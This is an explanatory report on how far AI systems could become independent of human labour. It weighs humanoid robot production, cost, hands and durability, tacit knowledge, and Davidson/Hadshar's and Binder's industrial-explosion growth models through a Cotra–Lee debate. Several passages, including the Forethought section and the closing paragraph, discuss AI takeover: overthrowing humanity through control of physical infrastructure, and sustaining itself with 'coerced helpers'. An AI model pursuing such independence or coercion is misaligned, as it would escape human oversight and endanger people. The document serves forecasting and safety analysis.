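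Lee's doubts about hands resemble Rodney Brooks's argument about touch, but robot hands are improving quickly. *Humanoid robots are coming* (Hindustan Times) reports that the best now match or surpass a human hand's dexterity. *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (City News Service) says that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands. Its newest model has touch sensors over its whole surface.

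Robots may not need very dexterous hands. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* that people farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The comparison somewhat overstates what robots could do with similar grippers, because many of these people also have one natural hand and can feel the pull of the cable. But factories can also avoid the need for gripping by bolting tools directly to a robot's arm.

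Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, although people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. The dispute about robot bodies therefore depends more on durability than on dexterity. Short battery life matters little where a robot can recharge, but a worn-out motor stops it until a person or machine replaces the part.

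### Ten million robots a year

Humanoid production is growing fast from a small base. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* reports Counterpoint's latest count, dated 3 December, of more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, makers will have shipped about 54,000 in 2026.

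Other counts are much higher. The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). An official at China's industry ministry expects the country to build more than 100,000 in 2026. The counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid, and some robots that have been built may not have reached customers yet.

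The average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to the Hindustan Times article. Some of the drop is probably because Unitree sold more small models, such as the child-sized G1, which costs around $13,500. A larger research humanoid from a big Chinese maker costs about $50,000, compared with around $1 million for an equivalent machine in the mid-2000s.

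Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, about 34% of shipments were for entertainment and 27% for research and data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or roughly 4,000 robots in all. The Reuters investigation also found that government purchases and subsidies support much of the demand, so growth could slow if governments lose interest.

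Forecasts for 2030 still imply that humanoid shipments will double about once a year. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects more than 510,000 in 2030, and Bank of America's analysts expect 1.2 million. From 54,000 in 2026, shipments would have to double about every 15 months to reach IDC's figure and about every 11 months to reach the bank's.

Ten yearly doublings multiply production by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, as Cotra assumed in the debate, makers would build about 10 million a year after a decade. Starting from 54,000 a year, they would reach that rate after seven or eight doublings.

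The number of robots working at any moment also depends on how long each one lasts. If production stays constant, that number equals yearly production multiplied by working life in years.

| Working life | Robots at work, with 10 million built a year |
|---|---|
| One week | 192,000 |
| Six months | 5 million |
| One year | 10 million |
| Five years | 50 million |

The last row assumes production has stayed at 10 million a year for five years. If it had just reached that level after doubling every year, about 14 million robots would be at work, most of them less than a year old.

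The one-week life comes from Lee, who imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory because its elbow motor has worn out. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but makers do have to work hard on durability. Life.ru, citing The Economist, reports that the American company Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last 20 million bends. A joint that bent every three seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that in about two years and three months.

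A whole robot could still need repairs much more often than any single joint. If a robot had 30 such joints, and they failed at random after 20 million bends on average, one would fail about every four weeks. If the joints mostly wore out near the end of their lives instead, the robot would run longer before its first failure. AgiBot told Global Times that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

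### Tacit knowledge and the last 1%

Durable robots would also need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Restarting the chip factories could take the rest of humanity decades, because the thousands of specialists who disappeared knew things nobody had written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

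Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because doing so is profitable. She adds that AI systems may become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee's example applies most strongly if people disappear suddenly. If AI takes over the work gradually, specialists can correct its mistakes for years before it has to manage alone. After a sudden loss, it would have to learn by trial and error while spare parts ran out and the power supply became less reliable.

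Lee also expects a small share of tasks to stay with people for a long time. It is often cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest than to build a robot that can do everything. Those tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

Suppose 100,000 mines, factories and substations each need half an hour of human work a day, at unpredictable times. If they were all in one place, about 6,250 people working eight-hour days could do the work. Keeping someone on call at every site around the clock would take at least 300,000 people in three shifts, most of whom would spend nearly all their time waiting.

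Cotra asked whether millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain a large AI population. Lee thinks it would take many more people than that, but isn't sure whether the number is in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Lee also thinks AI could direct a society of willing people, through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them.

Robots may not be the only route to self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks highly intelligent AI systems might have people and robots do laboratory research for them and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a different technology might be necessary, since metal and plastic don't heal the way living tissue does, but thinks it could take decades to develop. If Cotra is right about this, slow progress in humanoid robots would be less reassuring.

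### What is an industrial explosion?

If robots could do all the work of building robots and factories, their numbers could grow without more human workers. Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that might follow. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar warn that a faster explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on control of new physical infrastructure. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

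In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple a firm's, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these gains would multiply physical output by about ten. In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the last stage, very small machines do the building. Their numbers might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can.

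One estimate is that, in the robot stage, the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One method behind this estimate compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so it could in principle replace them in two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one year or less.

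Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best human workers might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They raise this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers and managers.

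They call the work a rough research note. Its main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix's final estimate is a few years. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed calculation from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

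The principle is easiest to see in an imaginary economy with one industry, which makes machines out of machines. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and energy, wears out d dollars of equipment, and requires k dollars of equipment in place. If the industry reinvests everything left over, it grows at a rate of

g = (1 − a − d)/k

With a = 0.5, d = 0.08 and k = 0.6, the rate is 0.7 per year, so output doubles in about one year (ln 2/0.7).

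With many industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Table A gives the materials each industry uses, D the equipment it wears out, and K the equipment it needs in place. The equation sets everything the economy makes (left side) equal to everything it uses or adds to its stock (right side). Binder solves for the growth rate g at which all the industries can expand together, a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

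The calculation assumes that AI can do all human work, that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, and that machines replace every worker. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces about four people who each work about 2,000 hours a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder also allows for construction delays and poorer ores.

Such an economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. In an example where people consume part of the output, these times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and there would be no one to staff extra factories.

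The real economy could not start at that speed, because it makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift between the two and finds that energy production would take roughly four to five years to double under plausible assumptions. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Turchin's guess that building an independent industry would take one year therefore looks far too short, at least with present technology.

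Chips might slow the growth further. One reader of Binder's series argued that the most advanced chips are so complex to make that more money may not speed up production much. Binder doubts this because chips are only a small share of the necessary equipment, but concedes that such a bottleneck may not be visible in the tables if it is counted within a larger industry. Lee's point about tacit knowledge also matters most here, because the tables cover only what a chip factory buys and so leave out its engineers' knowledge.

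The calculation is good evidence that factories aren't inherently too slow to copy themselves, but it can't show that AI will be able to run them. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

### Is hardware really not the bottleneck?

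Binder states that hardware is not the bottleneck for automating physical work. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and remotely controlled machines have handled radioactive material, built structures underwater and performed surgery. Those machines needed a person's judgement, which Binder expects AI to supply.

In Part 5 of the series, Binder sorts the tasks that a self-copying economy would need. More than half need no body or would be unnecessary without people. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% of looking at things or reading instruments. The remaining 33% require movement and hands. About half of this manual work is in factories and a third is outdoors. The rest, about 6% of all the labour, is installation, maintenance and repair.

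Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks would be too hard for today's hardware, even with excellent AI. These include routing floppy cables and working by feel inside a cabinet or behind a flange. Engineers could avoid some of these tasks by designing new equipment for robots to handle, with parts that click into place.

Lee's objection about durability is harder to answer. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it lasted only one week, it would do about $5,000 worth of work, a sixth of its price. A robot that took four to ten times as long as a person, as Physical Intelligence's did on household tasks, would have to last between six and 14 months to break even.

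A higher robot price alone would not stop the growth. When Binder assumed that robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, the economy still doubled in just over two years with factories running as they do now. But a robot that lasts one week instead of five years costs about 260 times as much per hour of work, a far larger increase than Binder tested.

Robots that break down often could still keep themselves running if they could repair each other. If robots fail after T hours of work on average, and each repair takes r hours of robot labour, repairs take up a fraction r/T of their total labour. For example, if each robot failed after 168 hours, or a week of continuous work, and took another robot 20 hours to fix, repairs would use about 12% of the population's labour, plus spare parts. Weekly breakdowns would therefore be manageable if robots could do the repairs on site, but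 unsustainable if every broken robot had to go back to the factory.

Factory arms run for years, and cars survive rain and dirt for over a decade with the help of mechanics. Binder's claim is convincing for machines like these, but it is still unproven for the light, many-jointed robots that would have to do the mechanics' work. Binder admits that reliability is hard to judge from choreographed videos and that frequent breakdowns would be a practical barrier.

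Binder and Lee also disagree less than they seem to, because an industrial explosion doesn't require AI to be self-sufficient. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into the remaining work, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Lee's scattered mines and substations would make this harder, since workers would have to move to them, but wouldn't prevent it. If all the human workers died, however, no one would be left to do the remaining tasks, and the AI systems couldn't keep running. Robots could therefore transform the economy, and give whoever controls them enormous military power, long before AI could survive without people.

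### What both sides would watch

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence should change their minds over the next two or three years. Both would watch how many humanoid robots are built and how capable they are, including their hands. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. A rapid increase in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would persuade Lee that self-sufficiency could come relatively soon. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, Cotra would expect the robot route to self-sufficiency to take longer.

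Of these measures, production, price and robot hands have moved towards Cotra's view in 2026. Durability is harder to assess because manufacturers publish shipment figures much more readily than breakdown figures.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much specialized machines count as progress towards AI self-sufficiency. These machines are much more common than humanoids, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Cotra would count any machine that took over work in chip factories or power plants. Lee thinks specialized machines could spread for decades and still leave people with the last 1% of the work, so only robots that can replace a whole worker would be a clear warning.

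Cotra would most like someone to map everything that AI production depends on and count the people it still needs. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee doesn't dispute this. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to keep itself running with only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.
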